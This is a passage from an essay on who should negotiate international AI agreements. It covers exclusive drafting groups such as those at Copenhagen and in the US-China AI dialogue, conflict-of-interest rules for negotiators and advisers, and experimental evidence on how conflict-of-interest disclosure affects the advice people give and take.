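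At the Seattle conference in 1999, African, Caribbean and Latin American ministers protested that they had no part in the Green Room meetings, and the conference collapsed. The WTO later relied more on coordinators who speak for regional and other groups and report back to them. Even so, when ministers tried to complete a trade deal in July 2008, an inner group of seven formed inside the Green Room: Australia, Brazil, China, the European Union, India, Japan and the United States. The seven failed to agree on how far poor countries could raise tariffs to protect their farmers, and the talks broke down for everyone.

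The 193 parties at the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009 had never agreed on a voting rule, so they worked by consensus. As the deadline approached, leaders and ministers from fewer than thirty countries took over the drafting. On the last evening, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the remaining disputes among themselves. President Barack Obama announced the deal to the press and flew home before most delegations had read it.

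The Danish chair gave the full conference one hour in the middle of the night to consider the text of the Copenhagen Accord. Tuvalu, Bolivia, Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan were among those that objected, so the conference could not adopt the accord and only "took note" of it, which gave it no legal force. The veto blocked formal adoption but did not bring the excluded countries into the drafting. More than 140 countries later associated themselves with the accord, and the following year's conference in Cancún took over most of its substance.

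There is a good case for having used a smaller drafting group at Copenhagen, because a full conference can't draft. If 193 delegations each speak for five minutes, one round takes sixteen hours. They also form 18,528 pairs whose positions might conflict, compared with 378 pairs among 28 countries and 10 among five. Before Copenhagen, two years of open negotiation had produced a text of about 200 pages, full of brackets marking disputed wording. The smaller group included the Maldives, Grenada, Ethiopia and Bangladesh as well as rich countries, and together its members produced most of the world's emissions.

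That argument justifies a small drafting group, but not one that chooses its own members or gives other countries only an hour to read its text. The full conference could elect the group by bloc, publish its membership, require each member to brief the countries it speaks for, and set a minimum reading time. The five leaders who made the final bargain in Copenhagen would have failed all of these requirements. Still, a formal drafting group can't stop powerful countries from meeting elsewhere, and if only those countries can make the main concessions, the others may have to accept what they agree.

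### The US-China dialogue on superintelligence

The dialogue between the United States and China starts with a small group. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the meeting as mainly about trade, with AI as an additional subject. China's commerce ministry called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI and placed it under their existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

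Bessent said US and Chinese officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing". They discussed setting up a formal dialogue on AI (Mueller, 2026, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*). The American side also proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Xi's state visit to Washington followed that week. Afterwards the White House announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a direct channel for reporting incidents. It did not define an incident, and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The White House also said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), still used the term "artificial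 intelligence". The difference may be trivial, but each government described the deal in its own words, and outsiders had to work out from two short statements what the two sides had agreed.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, ruled out a wider role for the dialogue. Kratsios wrote that it could not "drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan reported. When the United States signed a pact on AI supply chains with nine other countries, Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, objected to closed and exclusive small circles in AI, according to 曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, a China News Service report. China's own dialogue with the United States includes fewer countries than that pact.

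Bessent set out more ambitious aims on 10 November. He expected the coming summit in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue and the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But on 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

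<br>

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit, and discussed AI along with trade, Iran and farm exports. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump warned that AI regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026).

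The main result on AI was the understanding on military decisions. In a television interview the next day, quoted by AsiaOne, Bessent described its scope in at least two different ways. In one version, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first would cover an AI system that picks a single target, and the second might not. At the end of November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work in practice. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

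The named negotiators in New York were responsible for trade and finance, which made them an odd choice to decide what counts as a dangerous AI incident. Because the talks were bilateral, they excluded Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which supply essential parts of the AI chip industry, as well as the many countries that only use the technology. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, did attend the May and September summits, according to The Straits Times, but this does not mean he took part in the AI talks.

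So far, little of this binds other countries. A hotline between two nuclear powers probably benefits everyone, so a third country would have little reason to object. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders, according to Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The need for wider representation will grow if the dialogue moves from warnings to limits on what others may build.

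### The case for starting with two powers

Scher and colleagues provide the fullest argument for letting the United States and China go first. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. By these estimates, a deal between the two countries would provide most of the early delay, but they would have to bring in others soon afterwards.

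Their draft treaty would reach far beyond its first two members. It would ban AI training runs of 10²⁴ total operations or more, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule could affect a university in a country with no seat on the Executive Council.

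Other states would receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for joining, and might face sanctions for refusing. Scher and colleagues expect most to join willingly once they understand the danger. In that case, the two powers would lose little by giving them an early seat in the negotiations. But if that expectation is wrong, sanctions would pressure countries into signing terms they had little say in and could not safely refuse.

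*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that proposed thresholds for regulating models ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Proposals also differ on how often to revise the thresholds. One would have member states meet in Geneva at least once a year, while other researchers recommend changes as often as every couple of months. Almost two hundred governments could manage a yearly meeting, but they could hardly revise thresholds every couple of months. The paper instead proposes that an international network of AI safety institutes oversee audits, with authority to pause development. That would spread power more widely than a council of two, but the existing institutes it lists are mostly in rich countries.

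Two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, wrote the first draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. They submitted identical texts to a disarmament committee of eighteen nations in August 1967. Non-aligned countries then won a commitment that the nuclear powers would negotiate on disarmament, and states without nuclear weapons secured regular review conferences and a vote on the treaty's future after 25 years. They did not change the basic bargain, under which five states could keep nuclear weapons and all other members had to give them up. Starting with two powers made an agreement possible, and opening the draft to other states before signature improved it, but the two drafters kept the terms that mattered most to them.

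An AI treaty could follow the same order with stronger protection for latecomers. The first two members could make their limits temporary and reopen the text when a set number of countries had joined. Renewing it could require the agreement of both original members and a majority of the later ones. The first two would keep their vetoes, but they could not make their first bargain permanent by themselves.

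### The United Nations alternative

The United Nations offers many more seats but much less power. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. The panel assesses evidence but can't tell governments what to do. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favour of the members, with the United States and Paraguay against.

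The Global Dialogue is open to all member states and to companies, researchers and civil society. The Assembly scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. The co-chairs summarise each meeting, but the meetings do not produce a treaty. Small countries can speak without permission from the United States or China, but no participant can commit an American or Chinese laboratory to anything.

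The two forums could still be useful to each other. If the United States and China negotiated a limit on training, the panel could give other governments a technical assessment from neither side, and those governments could comment on a draft through the Global Dialogue. This would require the two powers to publish the draft early. The current US administration also opposes even a modest UN role.

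### People who cannot attend

Some people affected by an agreement can't send a representative. Future generations are the clearest case. An agreement on advanced AI could shape their lives more than those of the people who sign it, but they can't elect a delegate, give instructions or complain about the result, so someone else has to act as their proxy.

*Negotiating with the Future* (Kamijo et al., 2017) reports a laboratory test of a simple version in Japan. Groups of three chose between a larger payment, which reduced what later groups could earn, and a smaller payment, which did not. Without a proxy for later groups, 28% of groups chose the smaller payment, compared with 60% when one member was assigned that role. The proxy had no veto or extra vote, so the role alone seems to have changed the discussion. But the stakes were small, and no one was trying to bribe or mislead the proxy.

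Proxies with real authority have had trouble keeping it. Israel's parliament set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001, with the right to examine bills and ask for time to prepare an opinion. The power to delay legislation gave the commission considerable leverage, and parliament did not renew it when its term ended in 2006. Hungary created a separate ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and merged the office into that of a general ombudsman a few years later. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. Public bodies must respond to the commissioner's recommendations, but the commissioner can't stop a decision.

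Future people also cannot correct the mistakes of a proxy who speaks for them. One proxy might argue for a long halt to AI development because extinction would deprive future people of everything, while another might oppose it because a delay would deny them medical advances. Both could be sincere, and a government could appoint whichever one suited it. Giving such a person a deciding vote would create another intermediary whom nobody could recall. Letting the proxy delay the vote for a fixed period and publish objections would be safer, because living people would still make the decision but would have to answer those objections first.

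## Separating negotiators from those who stand to gain

Even when every affected group has a seat, a delegate can still profit personally from the terms. Rules can keep people who stand to gain out of the decision, or take the gain away from them. Each of the usual rules blocks only some gains.

### The tools

An *eligibility bar* excludes anyone with a specified tie. US law, for example, bars people from becoming US trade representative if they have ever advised a foreign government in a trade dispute or negotiation with the United States. This keeps out people who may still be loyal to a former client, but a negotiator could still favour a client they hope to work for later. It also rules out people who know the subject. In 2017 Congress waived the bar for Robert Lighthizer, a veteran trade lawyer who had once worked for foreign clients, and the Senate confirmed him by 82 votes to 14. The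 people a bar excludes may still be able to block the result. Iceland's members of parliament were excluded from the council that drafted a new constitution, but they could still block the draft.

*Divestment* means selling the asset that creates the conflict. Officials who sell their shares in an AI company no longer gain when a treaty raises the company's value, though they may still have friends there or hope to return. If the shares go to an adult child, or into a trust that relatives manage, the family still gains. Stakes in private companies are harder to sell, and an eager buyer may want a favour.

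*Recusal* lets officials keep an asset if they withdraw from decisions that affect it, but the subordinates who take over may know what their boss would like. Recusal suits narrow conflicts. A negotiator with shares in a chipmaker could sit out a dispute over one factory, but would have little left to do on a treaty that limits AI chips.

*Cooling-off periods* put time between public service and private work. A period before service weakens ties to an old employer, provided the person no longer holds its shares. A period after service makes a future job less useful as a reward. This matters because De Chiara and Schwarz's model suggests that firms may prefer job offers to bribes. Suppose a company job would pay $300,000 a year more than public service for the ten years before an official retires. A two-year ban cuts the extra pay from $3 million to $2.4 million, so a patient official keeps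 80% of the reward. The ban is more effective if the company can't credibly promise to hold the job open.

Another US rule covers officials who leave during treaty negotiations. For a year, they may not use confidential information from the talks to advise anyone else on the negotiations. But the rule applies only while the negotiations continue, so it does little about an official who leaves after the signing.

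An agreement may also create jobs, such as chief inspector or head of a secretariat, that its drafters would like to have. The US Constitution bars members of Congress from taking a federal office if Congress created it, or raised its pay, during their current term. Congress has avoided the pay rule by cutting the salary back, as it did in 1973 so that Senator William Saxbe could become attorney general. A ban like this also doesn't stop drafters from creating jobs for their friends.

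### The French decree of 1791

At the Philadelphia convention of 1787, Benjamin Franklin warned against generous pay for senators, because some of the younger delegates would probably become senators. The public might then accuse the convention of having "carved out places for ourselves". Elster (2011), in *Les décisions collectives (suite)*, a lecture on France's Constituent Assembly, uses this warning to illustrate the temptation of corruption. Yet the delegates did not ban themselves from office under the new constitution. George Washington, who had presided over the convention, became president, and James Madison entered the House of Representatives.

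The French took the opposite course in 1791. The National Constituent Assembly, which was writing the country's first constitution, decreed that none of its members could sit in the next legislature. Maximilien Robespierre proposed the motion, according to Wikipedia's *Self-denying Ordinance (French Revolution)*.

The decree stopped deputies from designing a legislature for their own benefit, but it covered only one legislature and did not limit their influence outside it. Robespierre remained powerful in the Jacobin Club, a political society, and won a seat in the National Convention the following year. The decree also removed some of his moderate rivals from the legislature. Some royalists voted for it, apparently in the hope that inexperienced successors would fail.

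The drawbacks were considerable. The new Legislative Assembly's 745 members were generally young and mostly lacked experience of national politics, according to Boundless' textbook chapter *The Legislative Assembly*. They declared war on Austria in April 1792 and suspended the king in August, according to Archontology's *France*. The Assembly lasted less than a year.

Inexperience was probably not the main cause. The king tried to flee the country in June 1791, a few weeks after the decree. The constitution depended on his cooperation, so it was in trouble whoever sat in the legislature. Many of the new deputies had also served in local government. Still, the French could have kept more experience at little risk, for example by letting former deputies advise the new committees without a vote.

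A ban on future office also makes it harder for drafters to trade votes. Drafters who expect to work together later can make such trades because each can punish the other for breaking a promise, as Elster (2015) points out. The ban therefore hinders both corrupt bargains and useful compromises.

### Arbitrators who also work as lawyers

Some conflicts of interest arise because a person holds two jobs at once. Thousands of investment treaties protect foreign companies, and most let a company bring a claim against a government before a panel of arbitrators, usually three. Many arbitrators also work as lawyers in other cases, a practice called *double-hatting*. Philippe Sands, an international lawyer who opposes the practice, describes someone who drafts a ruling on a disputed legal point in the morning and argues the same point for a client in the afternoon.

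Langford, Behn and Lie (2017), in *The Revolving Door in International Investment Arbitration*, studied 1,039 cases and the 3,910 people known to have worked on them. To measure double-hatting, they gave each person two points for every year in which they worked on at least two cases in different roles. The highest score was 40, or twenty years of double-hatting.

A companion article, *The Ethics and Empirics of Double Hatting*, counts the affected cases in a slightly larger set of 1,077. In 509 of them (47%), at least one arbitrator was working as a lawyer in another investment case at the same time. In another 118 (11%), only the lawyers had a second role, as arbitrators in other cases. The practice was concentrated among a few prominent people, and Langford and colleagues estimate that the number of affected cases would fall dramatically if 10 to 15 individuals stopped.

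These counts measure opportunities for bias, and many of the overlapping cases may have had nothing in common. However, two cases involving the French arbitrator Emmanuel Gaillard were connected. He sat on a panel hearing a claim against Ghana while representing a company that wanted to overturn an earlier ruling in favour of Morocco. Ghana was relying on that ruling in its defence. Gaillard had disclosed his work for the company, but in 2004 a court in The Hague told him to choose between the two roles, and he stopped representing the company.

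More than 600 people had served as arbitrators by 2017, so the argument that double-hatting is needed because few people are qualified is weak. Defenders of the practice also point out that new arbitrators need other income until they receive regular appointments. Roberts (2017), in *A Possible Approach to Transitional Double Hatting in Investor-State Arbitration*, worries that a strict ban could keep out younger and more diverse candidates, and suggests allowing overlap for a limited number of years or cases. Since most of the heaviest double-hatters were already well established, such a limit would still stop much of the practice.

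The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a code for arbitrators in July 2023. Its drafters had considered an absolute ban, according to Daily Jus' *Regulating Double-Hatting in Investment-Treaty Arbitration* (2022). The United States Council for International Business, a lobby group, takes credit for narrower limits in USCIB's *UNCITRAL Reaches Agreements on Code of Conduct for Arbitrators*. Under the final text, UNCITRAL's *Code of Conduct for Arbitrators in International Investment Dispute Resolution* (2024), an arbitrator may not work as a lawyer or expert witness in another case that overlaps in any of these ways:

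| What the two cases share | While serving as arbitrator | After serving |
|---|---|---|
| The same government measure | Barred | Barred for three years |
| The same or a related party | Barred | Barred for three years |
| The same clause of the same treaty | Barred | Barred for one year |

Because "same" means identical, an arbitrator could rule on one article of an energy treaty while arguing about another for a client. The code leaves penalties to other rules, and the parties to a case can agree to waive all these limits. A trade agreement between Canada and the European Union goes further and bars members of its investment tribunal from acting as lawyers in any investment dispute.

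A conflict-of-interest rule for negotiators of an AI treaty would need to cover the issues they advise on as well as the clients they advise. Someone negotiating a limit on computing power should not be advising a company on the same limit, even if that company has no other connection to the talks. Waivers would also be less appropriate than in arbitration, where the parties who waive the protection bear the risk themselves. Two governments negotiating a treaty could waive a rule that protects millions of people who have no part in the talks.

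### The sale of AI chips to the United Arab Emirates

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed on a framework that could let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips a year. The previous US administration had restricted such sales, partly because it feared the technology would reach China. One intended recipient was G42, an Emirati AI company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is also the UAE's national security adviser.

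Four months earlier, a company backed by Tahnoon had agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency firm. President Donald Trump, his sons and Steve Witkoff, now a presidential envoy, had co-founded the firm. Eric Trump signed the agreement, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm but Says 'I Know Nothing'* (2026). The stake became public only in January 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported it.

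According to Representative Greg Stanton's *Stanton Confronts Secretary Rubio Over Foreign Conflicts of Interest* (2026), the Witkoff family received $31 million from the sale, and Witkoff took part in talks on the chips with Tahnoon present. Stanton is a Democratic critic of the administration, and his statement relies mainly on press reports.

Whether the money affected the policy is disputed. Senate Democrats alleged in June 2026 that the UAE received a series of favourable decisions after investing (IANS, *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy*, 2026). But in September 2025, a New York Times investigation of the chip deal and a separate Emirati transaction with World Liberty found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one in return for the other. The administration also had a policy reason to allow the sales, since it wanted the UAE to keep using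 American technology instead of Chinese.

The White House has denied any conflict of interest and said Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children. It said in 2025 that Witkoff was giving up his interest in World Liberty. The company said that neither man took part in the sale of the stake and that the investment gave the buyer no influence over government policy. In November 2026 Trump confirmed that he was a co-owner but denied knowing anything about the Emirati investors. IBTimes UK's *Trump Struggles To Explain Why His Crypto Fortune Isn't Corrupt* (2026) reported that a *60 Minutes* interviewer asked that month why the family's crypto wealth was not the kind of corruption Trump had accused the Bidens of. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reported that the timing of the investment and the later chip approvals was still drawing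 scrutiny at the end of the month.

Even if all the denials are true, the arrangement still left the family with a large gain, because a trust run by Trump's children does not separate the family from the firm's profits. The main US conflict-of-interest law, which bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, exempts the president. For other officials, it also covers the financial interests of a spouse or a child under 18, but not those of adult children.

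Conflict-of-interest rules also need to cover payments made before an official takes office. The buyer agreed to the purchase before Trump took office, and selling the remaining shares afterwards would not return the money. A rule could cover such payments by, for example, barring officials from negotiating with any government whose senior members had invested in the officials' businesses in the previous two years. This would have required a different envoy in place of Witkoff, but applying it to a president would have meant handing the decision to a subordinate whom the president could dismiss.

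### When everyone has a stake

For some decisions, no impartial person is available. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, argues that the old legal maxim against judging one's own case is a half-truth. One example is the Philadelphia convention's debate over legislators' pay. Madison thought it indecent for members of Congress to set their own pay, but he also opposed letting the states pay them, because that would make them dependent on the states. Hamilton agreed on the second point, saying, "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid." The convention let Congress set its own pay and trusted voters to notice if it took too much.

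Courts have a similar exception, the *rule of necessity*, which one court summarised as "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified" (quoted in Bayer, 2007, *The Rule of Necessity*). Judges may hear a case in which they have an interest if nearly every other judge shares that interest.

Everyone would gain or lose from a major AI agreement, so banning anyone with an interest would leave nobody to negotiate. A workable rule would exclude only people who gain from particular terms in ways that the public does not. That distinction is hard to apply to investments. US ethics rules generally let officials work on a matter involving a company if they own no more than $15,000 of its shares, and largely exempt diversified funds. Suppose an official has $200,000 in a diversified fund with 8% of its assets in one chipmaker. The official's portion of that holding is $16,000, which would exceed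 the limit if held directly. The exemption is reasonable because millions of savers have similar holdings, but the official still has a financial stake in the chipmaker.

Expertise is a more serious problem, since most people who understand the most advanced AI models work for the companies that make them. Vermeule argues that people with a stake in a decision often have the strongest reason to learn about it, so impartial officials tend to know less. Suppose a draft treaty has ten loopholes. An impartial official finds and reports three, while an industry expert finds eight but reports only the four that don't help their employer. The expert has reported more loopholes than the official but may have hidden the four that matter most.

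A negotiator with no stake in the outcome might also work less hard than one whose country or community would suffer from a bad deal. Vermeule notes that institutions often defend their powers most vigorously when they have something to lose. This supports choosing delegates who share the interests of the people they represent, but not letting them own shares in the companies under discussion.

Vermeule recommends adding a precaution only if it does more good than harm, and looking for substitutes that sacrifice less expertise or independence. The US Congress, for instance, can expel its own members, but only by a two-thirds vote, which makes it harder for a majority to remove its opponents. Vermeule accepts that weighing the good against the harm usually involves guesswork.

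Most of these examples come from a system with elections, courts and the chance to reverse a mistake. An agreement that allowed an irreversible change in AI development would have fewer of those protections, so the same reasoning would justify stricter rules on who decides.

It may also be possible to let parties argue openly for their own interests. Elster once thought that constitution-making should exclude self-interest as far as possible. *Part I Design Processes* gives a later view, that an appeal to self-interest can be acceptable if other parties may appeal to theirs. An AI company could then argue for its own profits under its own name, as employers' delegates do at the International Labour Organization. But its opponents would need comparable resources, and people without a well-funded advocate would be at a disadvantage.

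### Letting interested experts advise but not decide

One answer is to let company experts explain the technology and comment on drafts, while people without a financial stake choose the terms. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer works roughly this way. Its technical panels have included engineers from companies that made or used the chemicals, who could say which substitutes worked, but governments decide when to phase the chemicals out. The comparison is imperfect because some large producers expected to profit from the substitutes, whereas AI companies may have no profitable replacement for the systems a treaty would restrict.

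An adviser who stands to gain from an agreement can mislead negotiators even without a vote. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models an expert whose claims a decision-maker can't check. Suppose the best limit on AI training could lie anywhere from 0 to 100 with equal probability, and the adviser always wants it 10 points higher than the best level. The negotiators know this and would discount any exact figure, so the adviser can credibly say only whether the best limit is below or above 30. The negotiators would then choose the midpoint of that range, 15 or 65. The cutoff is 30 because an adviser who knows the best limit is exactly 30 wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, and so has no reason to prefer either answer. An adviser who wants the limit 25 points higher can't credibly tell the negotiators anything about where the best limit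 lies.

In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan found that consulting two experts in turn is always useful when their biases point in opposite directions, but that adding the second brings no benefit when both are biased the same way. Two AI companies might expose each other's exaggerations about a rule that favours one of them, but both might want a looser overall limit. On the overall limit, negotiators would learn more by also hearing from an expert who favours a tighter one.

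Both models assume that the negotiators know which way each adviser leans but can't test what they hear. Negotiators could do better by asking advisers for claims that others can check, such as how much computing power a training run used. They also need some experts of their own, or they will have to accept claims that the advisers can't prove or disprove.

To hire those experts from AI companies, governments would have to compensate them for the restrictions. In the earlier example, a two-year ban on returning to industry would cost each person $600,000. Fully compensating a team of fifty would cost $30 million, which most governments interested in such a treaty could afford.

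## Disclosure of conflicts of interest

Even after divestment and recusal, some negotiators and advisers will have an interest in the outcome. Disclosing that interest makes other people aware of it but does not remove it. Disclosure takes little effort and excludes nobody with useful knowledge, which helps explain why nearly every conflict-of-interest policy includes it. But it protects the principals only if someone can act on the information.

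### From declaration to consequence

A disclosure rule has to list what people must declare, usually shares, debts and outside income. For talks on advanced AI, the list should also cover job offers, relatives' holdings and early access to a company's unreleased models. The rule must specify who files. If filing depends on a job title, a government can avoid the rule by giving the work to someone without the title. It would be safer to cover anyone who speaks to the counterpart on the principals' behalf, paid or not.

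Declarations can go to an ethics office, the public or both. An ethics office can see confidential details and ask questions, while journalists and political opponents may recognise a connection that the office missed.

A declaration of interests may be of no use if it is due after the agreement is signed. The watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, or CREW (2026), told the White House in a letter that the law gave a newly appointed envoy 30 days to file a public report. Bunau-Varilla signed away the canal zone after only twelve days as envoy. Negotiators should therefore file before their first meeting with the counterpart, and again whenever their interests change.

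Someone also has to check the contents of a disclosure. On US forms such as the *Periodic Transaction Report* filed by a White House aide (Lane, 2026), the official certifies that the statements are "true, complete and correct to the best of my knowledge". An ethics officer then gives an opinion "on the basis of information contained in this report". A reviewer who sees only the form can catch a declared asset that breaks a rule, but would need tax records, company registers or bank data to find an asset the filer left out.

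Finally, the rule must specify what follows from a declared conflict. Otherwise the reader has to work out how much the conflict matters and what to do about it. Take the earlier example of a negotiator who could have secured 60 units for the country but brought home 20. Suppose the legislature learns on the day of the vote that this person owns shares in the counterpart. Members have a reason to doubt the deal, but they can't see the missing 40 units, and rejecting the text would leave the country with nothing, so they would probably approve it anyway. If a rule had barred shareholders from the talks, disclosure beforehand could have kept this person out and gained the country the other 40 units.

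### How disclosure can make advice worse

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested what happens when readers have to correct for an adviser's conflict of interest themselves. In the experiment, 147 students guessed the value of coins in six jars. Advisers could examine each jar closely, while estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away and received an adviser's written suggestion. Estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate answer. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more, up to $5.50, when the estimator guessed too high. In one group, estimators could read about this incentive in a note in large bold type under the suggestion.

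The jars held $18.16 on average. The results come from Cain's doctoral dissertation, which Cain also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*:

| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
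| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators who knew about the incentive moved only about $2.50 further from the advice than those who did not, too little to offset the extra exaggeration. They made larger errors and earned less, although the difference in earnings fell just short of statistical significance.

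Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for why advisers may exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. The advisers may expect the listener to discount what they say, and they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both explanations in later experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

The coin experiment has a flaw. Nearly everyone undervalued the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes more accurate than an honest guess, and estimators who sensibly discounted it could end up less accurate. A second experiment, with 261 people, used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which participants estimated more accurately. The houses sold for about $190,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 when their incentive was hidden and $255,394 when they had to disclose it. Estimators discounted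 the disclosed advice significantly this time, yet Cain reports that disclosure affected people's earnings in much the same way as in the first experiment.

### Following advice one distrusts

People may also follow advice that they have stopped trusting. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain paired strangers recruited from the public in Pittsburgh. One person in each pair advised the other on which of two lotteries to choose. In a pilot test, 98% of people preferred the first lottery. Conflicted advisers won something only if the chooser took the second, and most of them recommended it.

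Among choosers who received bad advice from an adviser with a conflict of interest, 53% followed it when the adviser did not disclose the conflict, and 81% did when the adviser disclosed it in a note handed over in person. Choosers who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, because the disclosure works like a request for a favour. In a second experiment with larger prizes, up to a $50 voucher, disclosure raised compliance from 36% to 82%.

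Having someone else disclose the conflict reduced the pressure. In a third experiment, 84% of choosers followed the bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict, compared with 52% when the organisers disclosed it without the adviser's knowledge. But about the same percentage followed the advice in the first experiment when nobody disclosed the conflict, so outside disclosure may have avoided the harm without doing much good. Sah and colleagues also found less pressure when choosers could decide in private or change their minds later.

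### Giving people a chance to avoid the conflict

The advisers in these experiments could not avoid their conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let some advisers choose whether to have one. Advisees saw nine dots from a grid of 900 and estimated how many of the 900 were filled. Advisers knew the answer and could earn $10 if the advisee's guess was at least 100 too high.

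In the first experiment, where advisers could not avoid the conflict, disclosure again made their advice more inflated. Their estimates were on average 92 dots too high with disclosure and 29 dots too high without it. In the second experiment, advisers could instead choose a reward of $5 if the advisee was accurate. Without disclosure, 63% of advisers took the conflicted reward. When advisers knew they would have to reveal their choice, 33% took it, and the share of accurate advisees rose from 14% to 35%.

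A third experiment with 248 university alumni as advisers found the same pattern, with acceptance of the conflict falling from 39% to 16%. Among advisers who could choose whether to disclose, about 24% accepted the conflict, and everyone who turned it down chose to say so. Voluntary disclosure probably worked this well because the researchers told advisees whenever an adviser had declined to disclose. In ordinary life, people often don't notice a missing declaration.

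The few advisers who accepted the conflict under compulsory disclosure still gave advice 146 dots too high, almost the same as conflicted advisers who disclosed nothing. Disclosure helped because fewer advisers accepted a conflict, but it did not make those who did more honest. A government should therefore tell candidates, before appointing them, what they will have to declare, so that they can still sell an asset or decline the post. If a conflict remains, an ethics office rather than the negotiator should inform the legislature, because a personal confession might win sympathy.

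### From small prizes to diplomacy

These participants were not all students, since the first lottery experiment used members of the public with an average age of 45. But none of the participants had the training, staff or public reputation of a diplomat, and the most anyone could win was tiny compared with the stakes in a treaty. Raising the prizes did not weaken the panhandler effect, though Sah and colleagues acknowledge that studies of other economic games have produced mixed results on whether stakes matter.

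Laboratory results may also be too favourable to disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure tends to work best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Real advisers are often biased without knowing it, so their listeners have no lie to detect. In a field experiment at the Cleveland Clinic, Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) studied about 1,900 patients, some of whom received a letter before their appointment disclosing industry payments of $20,000 or more to their doctor. Many patients remembered the information, but the letters had no significant effect on trust or missed appointments. Changing negotiators in the middle of treaty talks would be difficult for a government, as changing doctors is for a sick person.

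*Keeping a Clean Reputation*, by Deck and Tracy, reports a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and concludes that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. A population bound by a treaty, however, usually has only one delegation and can't switch to another.

The social pressure to comply probably applies more to colleagues in a delegation than to a legislature that votes weeks later. Exaggeration is a more serious concern for the legislature, which relies on what negotiators report about the other side. The finding that people avoid conflicts they would have to declare may carry over best, because an envoy has more reputation to lose than an anonymous adviser. But an envoy may also have to give up millions of dollars to avoid a conflict, rather than ten dollars.

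### Jared Kushner's role as US envoy

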